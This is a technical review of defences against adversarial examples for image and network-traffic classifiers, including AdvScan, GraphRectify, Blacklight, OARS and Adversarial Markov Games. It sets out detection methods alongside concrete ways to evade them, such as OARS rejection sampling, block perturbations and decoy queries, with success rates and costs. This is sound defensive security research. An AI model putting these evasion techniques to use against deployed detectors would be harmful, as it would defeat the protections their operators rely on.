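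Three recent detectors use different signals. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures a device's power consumption. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) transfers a detector from one network to another. *Learning to Verify*, by the same two researchers, trains a second network, the verifier, to check the first one's answers. Their datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10, which contains photographs in ten classes but has far fewer labelled images than CIFAR-10.

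| | AdvScan | GraphRectify | Signature-guided verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and spoken commands, on two microcontrollers | CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with three changes of network | CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 |
| Detection | All but 40 adversarial inputs, in a test of 318,400 clean and adversarial inputs | 70.8% of inputs correctly sorted into clean and adversarial | 39% to 47% of L∞ attacks aimed at the detector |
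| False alarms | None | No rate reported | About 5% |
| Strongest adaptive test | Shrinking the change until AdvScan accepts it: no successful evasion | One-step attack on classifier and detector: AUC of 0.836 | L2 attack on classifier and verifier: 2.7% detected on CIFAR-10 |

**AdvScan** checks inputs to small networks on microcontrollers when the owner can't see inside the model, perhaps because a supplier licensed it as compiled software. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so unusual activations should change it. The owner puts a resistor in the power line and records the voltage across it while the chip computes the network's last layer. For each class, the owner records about 100 clean inputs, picks one recording as a template, and correlates the others with it to find the normal range of similarity. AdvScan then compares each new recording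 with the template for the predicted class. It flags the input if a t-test gives a probability below 1 in 100,000 that a normal recording would differ so much from the average. Running the check on the chip adds about 1.6 milliseconds to a classification that takes about 1 millisecond.

That threshold would solve the base-rate problem if it produced only the predicted ten or so false alarms per million clean inputs, but the prediction is accurate only if normal similarity values follow a bell curve far into its tails. Paul and Zuzak checked the shape with samples of 100 values, which reveal little about events that happen once in 100,000. Temperature changes and chip ageing can also cause false alarms, so the owner has to recalibrate from time to time.

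The adaptive test of AdvScan is weak because the attacker never searches for a change that would make the power consumption look normal, as an adaptive attack on this detector should. Instead, the attacker, who knows the threshold, starts with a large perturbation and reduces it until AdvScan accepts the input. In 500 runs for each attack method, the input always regained its correct label by the time AdvScan accepted it.

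One such attack could match inner activations, as Tramèr and colleagues already did against other detectors. AdvScan records the chip's power consumption only for the last layer. If the numbers entering that layer match those of an ordinary image, the chip does the same arithmetic and should consume the same power, apart from noise. An exact match may be impossible if the attacker can change the image only slightly, but the published tests don't show how close the match would have to be.

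An experiment meant to explain why AdvScan works is also flawed. Paul and Zuzak altered images of the digit 0 so that the network read them as 6, and found that the altered images produced activations far from those of ordinary zeros. Ordinary sixes would too, so the relevant comparison is between the altered images and ordinary sixes. Paul and Zuzak made that comparison for power consumption but not for activations.

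AdvScan's results with an external converter may not carry over to the version that runs entirely on the chip, which uses the chip's own converter. AdvScan filters the signal around 26.25 MHz, and recording that frequency directly requires more than 52.5 million samples a second. The external converter in the tests takes 105 million, but the converters built into the two microcontrollers take only about 5 million.

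**GraphRectify** is designed to keep a detector that reads activations working after an operator replaces the classifier. Without it, the old detector stops working because the new network's activations mean something different. GraphRectify summarises four inner layers as lists of 128 numbers and learns how those lists relate to each other in clean and adversarial images. After a change of network, it keeps what it learned fixed and trains only a small converter, which adjusts the new network's summaries to suit the old detector. The converter also uses the old network's summaries of the same image, so the operator has to keep running both networks.

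Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured GraphRectify mainly by its AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. GraphRectify's AUC averaged 0.877 across all their tests, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector without retraining. The advantage was largest when the new network was of a different type. But with only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better.

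Transfer therefore saves some retraining work, but the evidence for security is much weaker. An AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, so an operator can't use it for a base-rate calculation. Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUC because he could not derive a useful bound on robust accuracy from it.

All four attacks targeted the classifier and detector together. The one-step fast gradient sign method reduced GraphRectify's AUC to 0.836, but a 100-step attack reduced it only to 0.912, even though more steps should help the attacker. This is probably because the loss gives equal weight to the classifier's error and a penalty for detection. The classifier's error can grow without limit, so a long attack may keep making the classifier more confident in the wrong label instead of evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector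 also failed because of how it combined two goals. Until someone tries other weights, 0.836 is best read as an upper limit on GraphRectify's AUC under a good attack.

**The signature-guided verifier** starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained to recover the original label from adversarial examples. Each example must fool the classifier, make the verifier miss the true label, and produce the wrong class's signature, meaning the activations typical of that class. The system accepts the classifier's answer only if the verifier gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier answers "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" only 3%, the system will probably reject the image. With the chosen thresholds, the system also rejects about 5% of clean images.

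This detector had the most demanding adaptive tests of the three. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together, and for each dataset and attack they kept 1,000 examples that fooled the classifier in each of three training runs. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, the detector caught 38.8% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10, 41.7% on SVHN and 46.9% on STL-10. Confidence scores and other simple signals caught almost nothing when the attacks targeted them directly. In the example with 100 attacks in a million inputs, a detector with the CIFAR-10 rates would flag about 50,000 inputs, of which about 39 would be attacks.

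Under an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, detection fell to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, which is worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random. The change of norm is only part of the reason. The budget is also bigger, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 1.74. On STL-10, the verifier caught 62% of the L2 attacks. STL-10 images are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and if the test kept that size, the same L2 budget allows much less change per pixel.

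The signatures did not improve detection. Removing them reduced the share of PGD attacks that got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images. When the verifier was trained without adversarial examples, nearly every attack got through. The protection comes from adversarial training, applied to the verifier instead of the classifier.

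The second network, the verifier, may not be worth adding. On CIFAR-10 the classifier labels about 93% of clean images correctly, but nearly every attack fools it, and the verifier stops about 43% of those attacks at its working thresholds. Together they withstand attack on roughly 40% of images. Madry and colleagues' 2017 network withstands stronger attacks on 44.04% of images, under the same perturbation limit and without a detector. This comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and the verifier was trained on only half of the training images. The pair also keeps the original classifier's accuracy on the clean images it accepts, while the 2017 network makes more mistakes on clean images. However, later adversarially trained networks, though much larger, match the classifier's 93% accuracy on clean images and withstand attack on more than 70% of images.

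## Blacklight: detecting an attack from its queries

A black-box attack often needs hundreds or thousands of queries to find an adversarial example, and many of those queries are nearly identical. Stateful detection compares each new query with earlier ones and treats a close match as a sign of an attack.

### Why the queries look alike

Most query-based attacks repeat the same few operations. The attacker adds noise to the current image many times to estimate the gradient, then moves the image a short way. If the service returns only labels, the attacker also runs a binary search towards the original image to find where the label changes. An attack called NES, for example, estimates the gradient of the loss as

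g ≈ (1/σn) · [L(x + σu₁, y)·u₁ + … + L(x + σuₙ, y)·uₙ]

where each uᵢ is a list of random numbers, n is the number of queries and σ sets the size of the noise. The estimate describes the slope at x only if σ is small, so all n queries are close to x and to each other. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, measured this for eight attacks on ImageNet. Consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

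Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting the queries an attacker uses to search for an adversarial example, instead of the example itself. Their detector uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It stores these lists separately for each account and computes the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average is too small, the service bans the account.

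Banning accounts does little if the attacker can easily open more. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the detector caught an attack after about 52 queries. The attacker then carried on from a new account, and 85% to 100% of attacks succeeded, the same as with no detector. The attacks in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) needed an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. Pooling queries from all accounts would solve this, but the detector would then have to search every stored query. Searching a million stored queries took about 12 seconds for each new query, while classifying the image took 50 milliseconds.

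### How Blacklight works

Blacklight compares each query with all earlier ones, whichever account they came from, and uses short fingerprints to make this fast. With the published settings, it processes a CIFAR-10 image as follows:

1. Add a secret random number to each of the 3,072 pixel values, wrap the result round at 255, divide by 50 and round down.
2. Put the rounded values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
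3. Apply a one-way hash function to each window, together with another secret number. The result is a large number that changes unpredictably if any value in the window changes.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Count how many of these hashes appear in each stored fingerprint. If any count is above 25, reject the query. Otherwise, send the original image to the classifier.

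Identical windows produce identical hashes, so two images that share most of their windows also share most of their largest hashes. An attacker who doesn't know the secret numbers can't predict which windows will be in the fingerprint.

Suppose a pixel value is 120 and its secret number is 17. Their sum is 137, which divided by 50 and rounded down gives 2. Raising the value to 124 makes the sum 141, which also gives 2, so the change has no effect. If the attacker changes every value in the image by one level, about 2.4% of the rounded values change. A window of 20 values then stays the same with a probability of 0.9765²⁰, or about 62%. The new fingerprint shares about 31 of its 50 hashes with the old one, so Blacklight rejects the query.

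If every value changes by three levels, only about 23% of the windows stay the same. The fingerprints share about 12 hashes, and the query passes. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) proved an upper bound on the chance of a rejection when D of the N hashes differ. It is the chance of picking more than 25 shared hashes in 50 random draws from N:

P(reject) ≤ sum over k from 26 to 50 of C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50)

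where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bound is about 95% when 62% of the hashes match, but less than 1 in 100,000 when 23% match. Blacklight therefore depends on attackers being unable to learn much from queries that differ by more than a few levels per value.

### Detection rates, false alarms and cost

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. They ran eight attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset (500 for ImageNet), with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack finished. It rejected more than 96% of the queries from seven of the attacks, usually starting within the first eight queries. The exception was the Boundary attack, which starts from an image of another class and approaches the original slowly. Blacklight rejected only about 64% of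 its queries on the three datasets with smaller images, but 95% on ImageNet.

No attack succeeded, even though the attackers kept sending queries after each rejection. Without Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded on 89% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images.

The false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on test images from the four datasets and 0.37% on a million ImageNet images. To see whether similar photographs would cause more false alarms, Li and colleagues downloaded 80,000 Flickr images for each of 20 search terms. The rate again averaged 0.37% and was highest for "snail", at 1.01%. For frames from videos of celebrities, it was 1.74%.

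These tests left out exact duplicates, which Blacklight would reject. Each Flickr search returned an average of 1,036 duplicates, and counting them would raise the rate to about 1.7%. An operator could probably exempt exact duplicates, since an attacker learns nothing new from getting the same answer to the same image.

Blacklight adds little overhead for small images. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, and checking a CIFAR-10 query takes 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop processor, however many fingerprints the database holds. ImageNet queries take about 20 milliseconds with a graphics processor. The operator has to clear the database regularly, perhaps once a day, so an attacker could pause after each rejection and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues estimate that the fastest attack would take about three years this way.

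Li and colleagues also tried to defeat Blacklight. An attacker who knew the window size and rounding step, but not the secret numbers, could design queries that Blacklight accepted. The attacks still failed. They concluded that an attacker could not avoid detection and still make progress, because the changes needed to avoid rejection made the answers too imprecise to guide the search.

### OARS: learning from the rejections

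Feng and colleagues found that attackers can do both. Each rejection tells the attacker that a query was too close to an earlier one, so the attacker can use the detector to find out how different the queries have to be. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), adds two steps to an existing attack:

- **Adapt.** Send a few queries with a certain amount of noise. If the service rejects too many, increase the noise; otherwise, reduce it. A binary search finds the smallest amount that keeps rejections below a chosen rate.
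- **Resample.** Run the attack with that amount of noise, and replace any rejected query with a new random one.

The attacker uses the same approach to choose how far to move the image and when to stop searching for the boundary. They do not need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it has one. The noise makes each answer less informative than in an ordinary attack, but the attacker uses no more than necessary, and averaging many answers still gives a useful direction.

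Feng and colleagues tested six attacks against Blacklight with its published settings, using 100 images per dataset. None succeeded without OARS. The table shows the success rates with OARS, followed by the average number of queries in a successful attack.

| Attack | Service returns | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
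| HSJA | Label only | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label only | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label only | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label only | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The attacks without OARS stopped at the first rejection, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of OARS. Replacing rejected queries alone raised SurFree's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 79%, and adapting the noise added only two percentage points. But replacing rejected queries alone did not help the three attacks that estimate gradients against Blacklight. An older evasion method, which randomly rotates, shifts and zooms each query, failed for every attack except Square.

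The operator could make Blacklight stricter, but OARS would compensate by adding more noise. When Feng and colleagues lowered the share of matching hashes needed for a rejection from 50% to 30%, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time on CIFAR-10. The Square attack succeeded 95% of the time even when Blacklight was combined with PIHA, another hash-based detector. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detection and false alarms mathematically and gives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of such detectors.

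Blacklight adds little to the cost of attacking a single image. NES needs about 900 queries per CIFAR-10 image without a defence, and 1,540 when it uses OARS against Blacklight. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the difference is less than a dollar. The largest increase, for HSJA on ImageNet, was about $18.

### Using changes in the scores over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) starts from the problem of false alarms, such as Blacklight rejecting most of the similar frames that a fixed security camera produces. The classifier's scores for these frames, also called soft labels, should go up and down without a pattern, whereas an attacker bases each query on earlier answers and gradually pushes the scores in one direction. The operator can record the scores even if the service returns only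 the top label.

The detector works in two phases. The first finds groups of similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but with coarser rounding and more randomness. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the score of the class predicted for the first query and follows it through the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly each value in a series depends on earlier ones:

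Q = n(n + 2) · [ρ₁²/(n − 1) + ρ₂²/(n − 2) + … + ρ_h²/(n − h)]

Here n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, up to a maximum gap of h. The detector flags the group if unrelated scores would produce a Q this large less than 2.5% of the time. With 15 queries and h = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q ≈ 6.6, which has about a 1% probability of occurring by chance, so the detector flags the group. A correlation of 0.3 gives Q ≈ 1.6, which has about a 20% probability, so the group is not flagged.

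In one test, Lee and colleagues used 100 sequences from ordinary attacks and 300 harmless ones, each with 50 queries. The harmless sequences were random images, noisy copies of one image and camera frames. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged 97 of the 100 sequences of noisy copies and all 100 sequences of camera frames. The improvement on camera footage looks real, although zero false alarms in 300 sequences is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%.

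Blacklight's second phase starts only after 15 similar queries, so it misses attacks that succeed in fewer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the Square attack with random rotations and shifts succeeded against Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 images, after an average of two queries.

The evidence that the new detector stops OARS is weaker. Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first phase, using two attacks and 20 images per dataset, and none succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their versions of these attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence for the new detector. The ImageNet result is more useful because the same attacks succeeded against Blacklight there 35% and 55% of the time. Still, no successes in 20 attempts doesn't rule out a true success rate as high as 14%.

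Lee and colleagues argue that avoiding detection would take so much noise that the attack would be pointless. OARS did need about twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight. But that noise is in the queries and does not have to be in the final adversarial image. An attacker can average the answers to very noisy queries and use the result to make a much smaller change to the image. Extra noise should increase the number of queries an attack needs, but Lee and colleagues do not show that it makes success impossible. They acknowledge this when reporting the experiment, but later write that OARS succeeded with a substantial amount of noise, which contradicts their 0% result.

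They also didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores. For example, an attacker using NES can send the queries for one gradient estimate in any order, and any attacker could mix in similar images as decoys. Either might weaken the correlation that the second phase measures.

The same paper describes another way to evade Blacklight. The attacker divides the image into blocks of 20 values and raises or lowers one random value in each block by 50, the size of Blacklight's rounding step. This changes the hashes of most windows. The root-mean-square change is about 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the L2 budget of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues report that a Boundary attack with this change evaded Blacklight, but they show an example without giving a success rate.

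### Changing the scores instead of rejecting the query

If rejections help the attacker, the operator could answer every query but make the answers less useful. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) do this in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* by adding random noise to each query before classifying it. In their analysis, the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the noise the attacker adds, so an attacker can respond by adding more.

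*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) changes the scores a model returns. Many attacks keep a change to the image only if it reduces the margin, the gap between the scores of the correct class and its closest rival. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of width 6 and reverses the order of the values within each interval. A true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. An attacker who reduces the margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees it rise from 1 to 2 and discards a useful change. The predicted label stays the same, and the defence adjusts the scores so that they remain accurate measures of confidence.

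On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this defence kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of the Square attack, while the best adversarially trained network in the comparison kept 67.44%. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't improve worst-case robustness, because the classifier still has the same adversarial examples. It also doesn't protect against attacks that use only labels, since it doesn't change the labels. A large enough change can still move the image into the next interval, where the reported margin suddenly drops. A smoother version makes this pattern harder to spot, and its designers report that it also misled attackers who tried to work around the defence.

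Feng and colleagues point out that if a defence returns random labels for suspicious queries, someone who sends the same image twice could get a wrong label without changing a pixel. Adversarial Markov Games, which also tested Blacklight, uses reinforcement learning to choose the responses.

### An adversarial example sent once

Stateful detection can't recognise an attack that doesn't need similar queries. An attacker who develops the image on a substitute model sends only the finished version to the real service. If that image resembles nothing in the database, Blacklight treats it like any other new image. The same applies if the attacker can search offline on a copy of the real model, perhaps because the model runs on a phone or its parameters are public.

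Li and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight can't stop transferred examples and suggest adding adversarial training. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also recommended pairing their detector with a defence against transfer. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight in front of three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. An attack that used a substitute model had a 0% success rate, and Blacklight detected query-based attacks as well as before. But the substitute attack dated from 2017, and researchers had since developed methods that make adversarial examples transfer better. Only the adversarially trained networks could protect against those, because Blacklight would still have only one query to examine.

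## Adversarial Markov Games: a defender trained by reinforcement learning

OARS gets past Blacklight by learning from Blacklight's rejections. Hooda and colleagues note that designers of stateful defences usually set the similarity threshold by hand, based on what works well in tests. Adversarial Markov Games (AMG), a framework first published in 2023, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a defender that sets a new threshold for every query. When the defender flags a query, the service returns a wrong label instead of rejecting it, so the attacker gets no explicit sign of detection.

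### Attacking with labels alone

The AMG tests use two attacks, HSJA and BAGS, that need only the predicted label. Both are targeted. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a particular photograph of a cat as a truck. The attack starts from an ordinary picture of a truck, which already has the desired label, and moves it towards the cat while keeping that label. HSJA repeats three stages:

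1. Search along the line between the current picture and the cat for the point where the label changes.
2. Send many slightly altered copies of the picture at that point, called probes here, and record which ones the model still labels "truck".
3. Use the answers to estimate which direction leads back into the "truck" region, and jump that way. This makes room for another move towards the cat.

The estimate in stage 3 is

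(1/B) · (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B)

where B is the number of probes, uᵢ is the random direction of probe i, and φᵢ is +1 if the model labels that probe "truck" and −1 otherwise.

BAGS is simpler. It takes a random sideways step along the boundary, then a step towards the cat, so every query is a possible adversarial example.

Adversarial Markov Games argues that adversarial training can't stop these attacks on its own, because HSJA converges as long as the model returns its true labels. That doesn't fully support the claim, because HSJA may converge to a picture that no small change can improve but that is still far from the cat. A sounder argument is that a classifier with no memory must give the same image the same label whoever sends it, so a service has to take earlier queries into account to mislead attackers without misleading honest users.

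### The radius and the wrong answer

The defence converts each query into a short list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists to an image and its noisy, rotated or cropped copies. It then measures the distance z between the new query's list and that of the last query it flagged. The defender chooses a radius h between 0 and 1. If z is smaller than h, the defence flags the new query and the service returns the model's second most likely class. Otherwise the service returns the most likely class.

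If the service flags every HSJA probe and the attacker always sees a label other than "truck", every φᵢ is −1 and the estimate is the negated average of random directions. It contains no information about the boundary, so the next jump goes in a random direction.

But returning the second most likely class doesn't always have this effect. On the cat's side of the boundary, "cat" is the top class and "truck" is probably second, so a flagged probe there would get the label "truck". If the service flagged all the probes, nearly every answer would be reversed, and an attacker who realised this could reverse the estimate and carry on. The designers' proof assumes that flagged queries never get the target label, but an operator who doesn't know the target can't guarantee that. The published tests don't include an attacker who tries to exploit the reversal.

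### States, actions and rewards

Adversarial Markov Games (AMG) models the attacker and defender as players in a turn-based game, where each sees only part of what is happening. Honest users' queries arrive at random between the attacker's.

| | Attacker using HSJA | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| State | Queries used, distance from the original image, recent progress | The new query's differences from the last 25 flagged ones, summarised in 64 numbers |
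| Action | Size and number of probes, size of the jump | Radius h |
| Reward | Higher for getting closer to the original image | Higher for a wide radius on attack queries and a narrow one on honest queries |

If changing these settings isn't enough to beat the defence, the attacker can also rotate, crop, flip or brighten the queries, and it learns how strongly and how often to do so.

In one of several reward formulas the designers tried, the defender receives h − z for an attack query, 1 − h for an honest query that gets the correct label, and −1 for an honest query that gets a wrong one. For an attack query at distance z = 0.3, a radius of h = 0.5 gives a reward of 0.2, and a radius of h = 0.2 gives −0.1. Widening the radius by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward if the query is an attack and subtracts 0.1 if it is honest. Even without the penalty for wrong labels, a wider radius therefore raises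 the expected immediate reward only if q, the probability that the query is an attack, is above one half. The defender's main task is to judge which queries are probably attacks, which is an ordinary classification problem.

Both players learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected, while limiting the size of each update. It maximises the average of

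min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

where A is how much better than expected the action turned out, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With c = 0.2, a successful action whose probability was 0.10 earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12.

### Why a fixed defence can be exploited

Once the defender stops learning, its responses follow a fixed rule, so the attacker can treat the defender as part of the environment. Suppose the radius is always 0.4 and the attacker's probes land 0.3 from the last flagged query. The defender gives wrong answers, and the attack makes no progress. If the attacker tries larger probes that land at 0.45, the answers become truthful and the reward goes up, so PPO makes larger probes more likely, even if the attacker doesn't know there is a radius.

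Adversarial Markov Games proves a version of this in which the attacker's reward is the number of unflagged queries. An attacker could maximise that reward by sending unrelated photographs, so the rewards in the experiments also measure progress towards the original image.

They also claim that any fixed policy in a game like this is exploitable, which is too strong. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random with equal probabilities is a fixed policy, and no opponent can gain an advantage over it. A fixed defence could be safe in the same way, but nobody has shown how to find one for the game between attacker and defender. The designers instead train the two players in turn, each against the strongest opponent found so far, which is held fixed.

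### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used a small network with 91.69% clean accuracy. Each attack could use up to 5,000 queries and succeeded if the final image was within an L2 distance of 3 from the original. Starting images were at an average distance of 20 from the original. The table shows the share of 100 test attacks that succeeded. An "ordinary" attacker uses the attack's default settings.

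| Attacker | Defender | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 100% | 5% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Fixed radius | 7% | 0% |
| Learning | Fixed radius | 85% | 93% |
| Ordinary | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning (attacker's best case) | 23% | 5% |
| Learning | Learning (defender's best case) | 1% | 0% |

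HSJA succeeded against the fixed radius 7% of the time with default settings but 85% of the time after the attacker had learned better ones, so a test without the learning attacker would have made this defence look much stronger than it was. The trained defender did far better, holding HSJA to 2% even after the attack had adapted to it. However, BAGS reached 30% against its frozen defender, so the 2% figure alone overstates the protection.

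The last two rows come from the same set-up. When both players learn at once, the outcome depends on the training settings and reward formulas, and PPO is no longer guaranteed to converge. HSJA did better against a defender that was still learning (23%) than against the frozen one (2%), so constant learning isn't always an advantage for the defender. With only 100 attacks per test, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and a measured rate of 23% is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 32%.

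The defence was less effective on MNIST, where learning attackers succeeded 36% of the time with HSJA and 39% with BAGS against frozen defenders. Ordinary HSJA succeeded 73% of the time against an undefended model.

Adversarial Markov Games concludes that adversarial training adds only limited robustness against these attacks, but this is partly because it counts an attack as successful at any L2 distance up to 3. That is six times the usual budget in L2 tests on CIFAR-10, and if spread evenly it lets the attacker change every pixel value by about 14/255. Ordinary HSJA stayed within that distance every time, with or without adversarial training, but adversarial training raised its average final distance from 0.41 to 0.75. Adding adversarial training to the learned defence also reduced BAGS's success rate against the frozen defender from 30% to 9%, and HSJA's highest success rate against a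 learning defender from 23% to 12%.

It is unclear how much of the protection comes from reinforcement learning. The designers first gave the defender hand-made measurements for HSJA, such as distances and the model's internal activations, but it failed to learn from them. It succeeded only with the 64-number summary, which comes from a separate network trained to distinguish HSJA's queries from benign ones. A conventional classifier that used the same summary to choose between a wide and a narrow radius might do as well, but the designers report no such comparison.

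### Comparison with Blacklight and OARS

Ordinary HSJA succeeded against Blacklight 15% of the time, HSJA with OARS 50%, and the learning attacker 78%, rising to 98% with BAGS. The OARS figure is not directly comparable with the results of Feng and colleagues, because AMG's version of Blacklight returned a non-target label instead of the rejection that OARS was designed to use as a signal.

HSJA with OARS also succeeded 50% of the time against an AMG defender trained without OARS, so on this test the learned defence was no better than Blacklight. Retraining the defender against OARS reduced the attack's success rate to 5%. This is a serious weakness, because an operator can't train against an attack that nobody has published yet. The defender did transfer well on MNIST, where OARS never succeeded against it.

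### Honest users and other limits

Clean accuracy stayed above 91.3% in all these tests, but half of the queries came from an attacker. When the designers removed the attacks without retraining the defender, clean accuracy fell to between 90.48% and 90.95%. The lowest figure means about 12,000 more wrong answers per million queries than the undefended model, which has 91.69% accuracy. Blacklight's false alarms are rarer in most tests, and its users know that the service has rejected their query, whereas AMG's users get a wrong label with no warning. The designers suggest retraining the defender for the expected share of attacks, which would probably help honest users, but they don't show how this would affect detection.

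The limit of 5,000 queries also favours the defence. The designers chose it to keep training manageable, but they found that attackers kept getting closer to the original image with larger budgets. The limit also excludes the queries used to train the attacker. For HSJA, the training settings list totals of 5,000 to 50,000 queries, which would cost at most $75 at the prices mentioned earlier.

The tests allow only one attack at a time. The defence compares each new query with the last flagged one, so two simultaneous attacks on different images could each keep moving that reference point away from the other. The designers say their list of flagged queries could be extended to handle this. They tested only small images and targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than untargeted ones. Like Blacklight, the defence does not protect against an adversarial example developed elsewhere and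 sent once.

### Learning which attacks to train on

Reinforcement learning can also help during training. The inner attack of adversarial training normally uses the same settings for every image. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the strategy network, to choose three PGD settings for each image: a perturbation budget from 3/255 to 15/255, a step size from 1/255 to 6/255, and a step count from 3 to 15.

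The strategy network can't learn by ordinary gradient descent, because the loss has no usable gradient with respect to choices such as the number of steps. Jia and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO. It samples settings a for image x, measures a reward R, and changes the strategy network's parameters in the direction

average of R · ∇ log p(a | x)

where p(a | x) is the probability the strategy network gave to those settings. The reward has three parts:

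R = L₁ + 2L₂ + 4L₃

L₁ is the classifier's loss on the adversarial image. L₂ and L₃ measure the classifier after one training step on that image. L₂ is minus its loss under a standard ten-step PGD attack, and L₃ is minus its loss on the clean image. The reward therefore favours attacks that fool the classifier now but improve it once it has trained on them. At first the strategy network chose budgets from the whole range, and later it mostly chose large ones.

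The table shows results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. AWP also perturbs the network's parameters during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, without and with LAS-AT | Robust accuracy, without and with LAS-AT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.17% → 86.23% | 51.69% → 53.58% |
| TRADES | 85.72% → 85.24% | 53.40% → 54.15% |
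| AWP | 85.57% → 87.74% | 53.90% → 55.52% |

The strategy network is no longer needed after training, so an attacker faces an ordinary fixed classifier, which AutoAttack tests well. That makes these modest gains more trustworthy than AMG's larger ones. LAS-AT did better than a random search over the same settings, which suggests that learning the settings is useful. On a smaller network, LAS-AT increased training time from 261 to 365 minutes.

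The benefit was smaller on a larger network, where LAS-AT with AWP reached 57.61% robust accuracy, compared with 57.20% for the best earlier result without extra data. The same architecture gained nearly nine points from extra real images, so an operator with a limited budget should probably spend it on data first.

In *Adversarial Training for Machine Learning Classifiers Against Multiple Adversaries*, Quadri (2025) used a reinforcement-learning agent to adjust training settings and gave more weight to vulnerable images. After one pass over CIFAR-10, robustness was 66.18%, compared with 64.72% for standard adversarial training. Both figures are well above the best RobustBench result for networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, so the test attack was probably much weaker than AutoAttack.

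### Choosing a defence by supervised learning

*DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) showed that adapting a defence to each input doesn't require reinforcement learning. The system protects intrusion detection models, which label network traffic as normal or malicious. For each input, a classifier built from decision trees chooses one of nine defences, which include adversarial training and feature squeezing. To train the classifier, Chen and colleagues ran all nine on adversarial inputs and labelled each input with the defence that did best. Supervised learning is enough because one choice doesn't affect the next input, whereas in AMG a wrong answer can change what the attacker sends next.

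On one dataset, DYNAMITE had an average macro F1 score of 77.49%, compared with 69.59% for the best single defence. On the other, an industrial dataset, the averages were 66.73% and 58.52%. Macro F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms in each class and gives every class equal weight.

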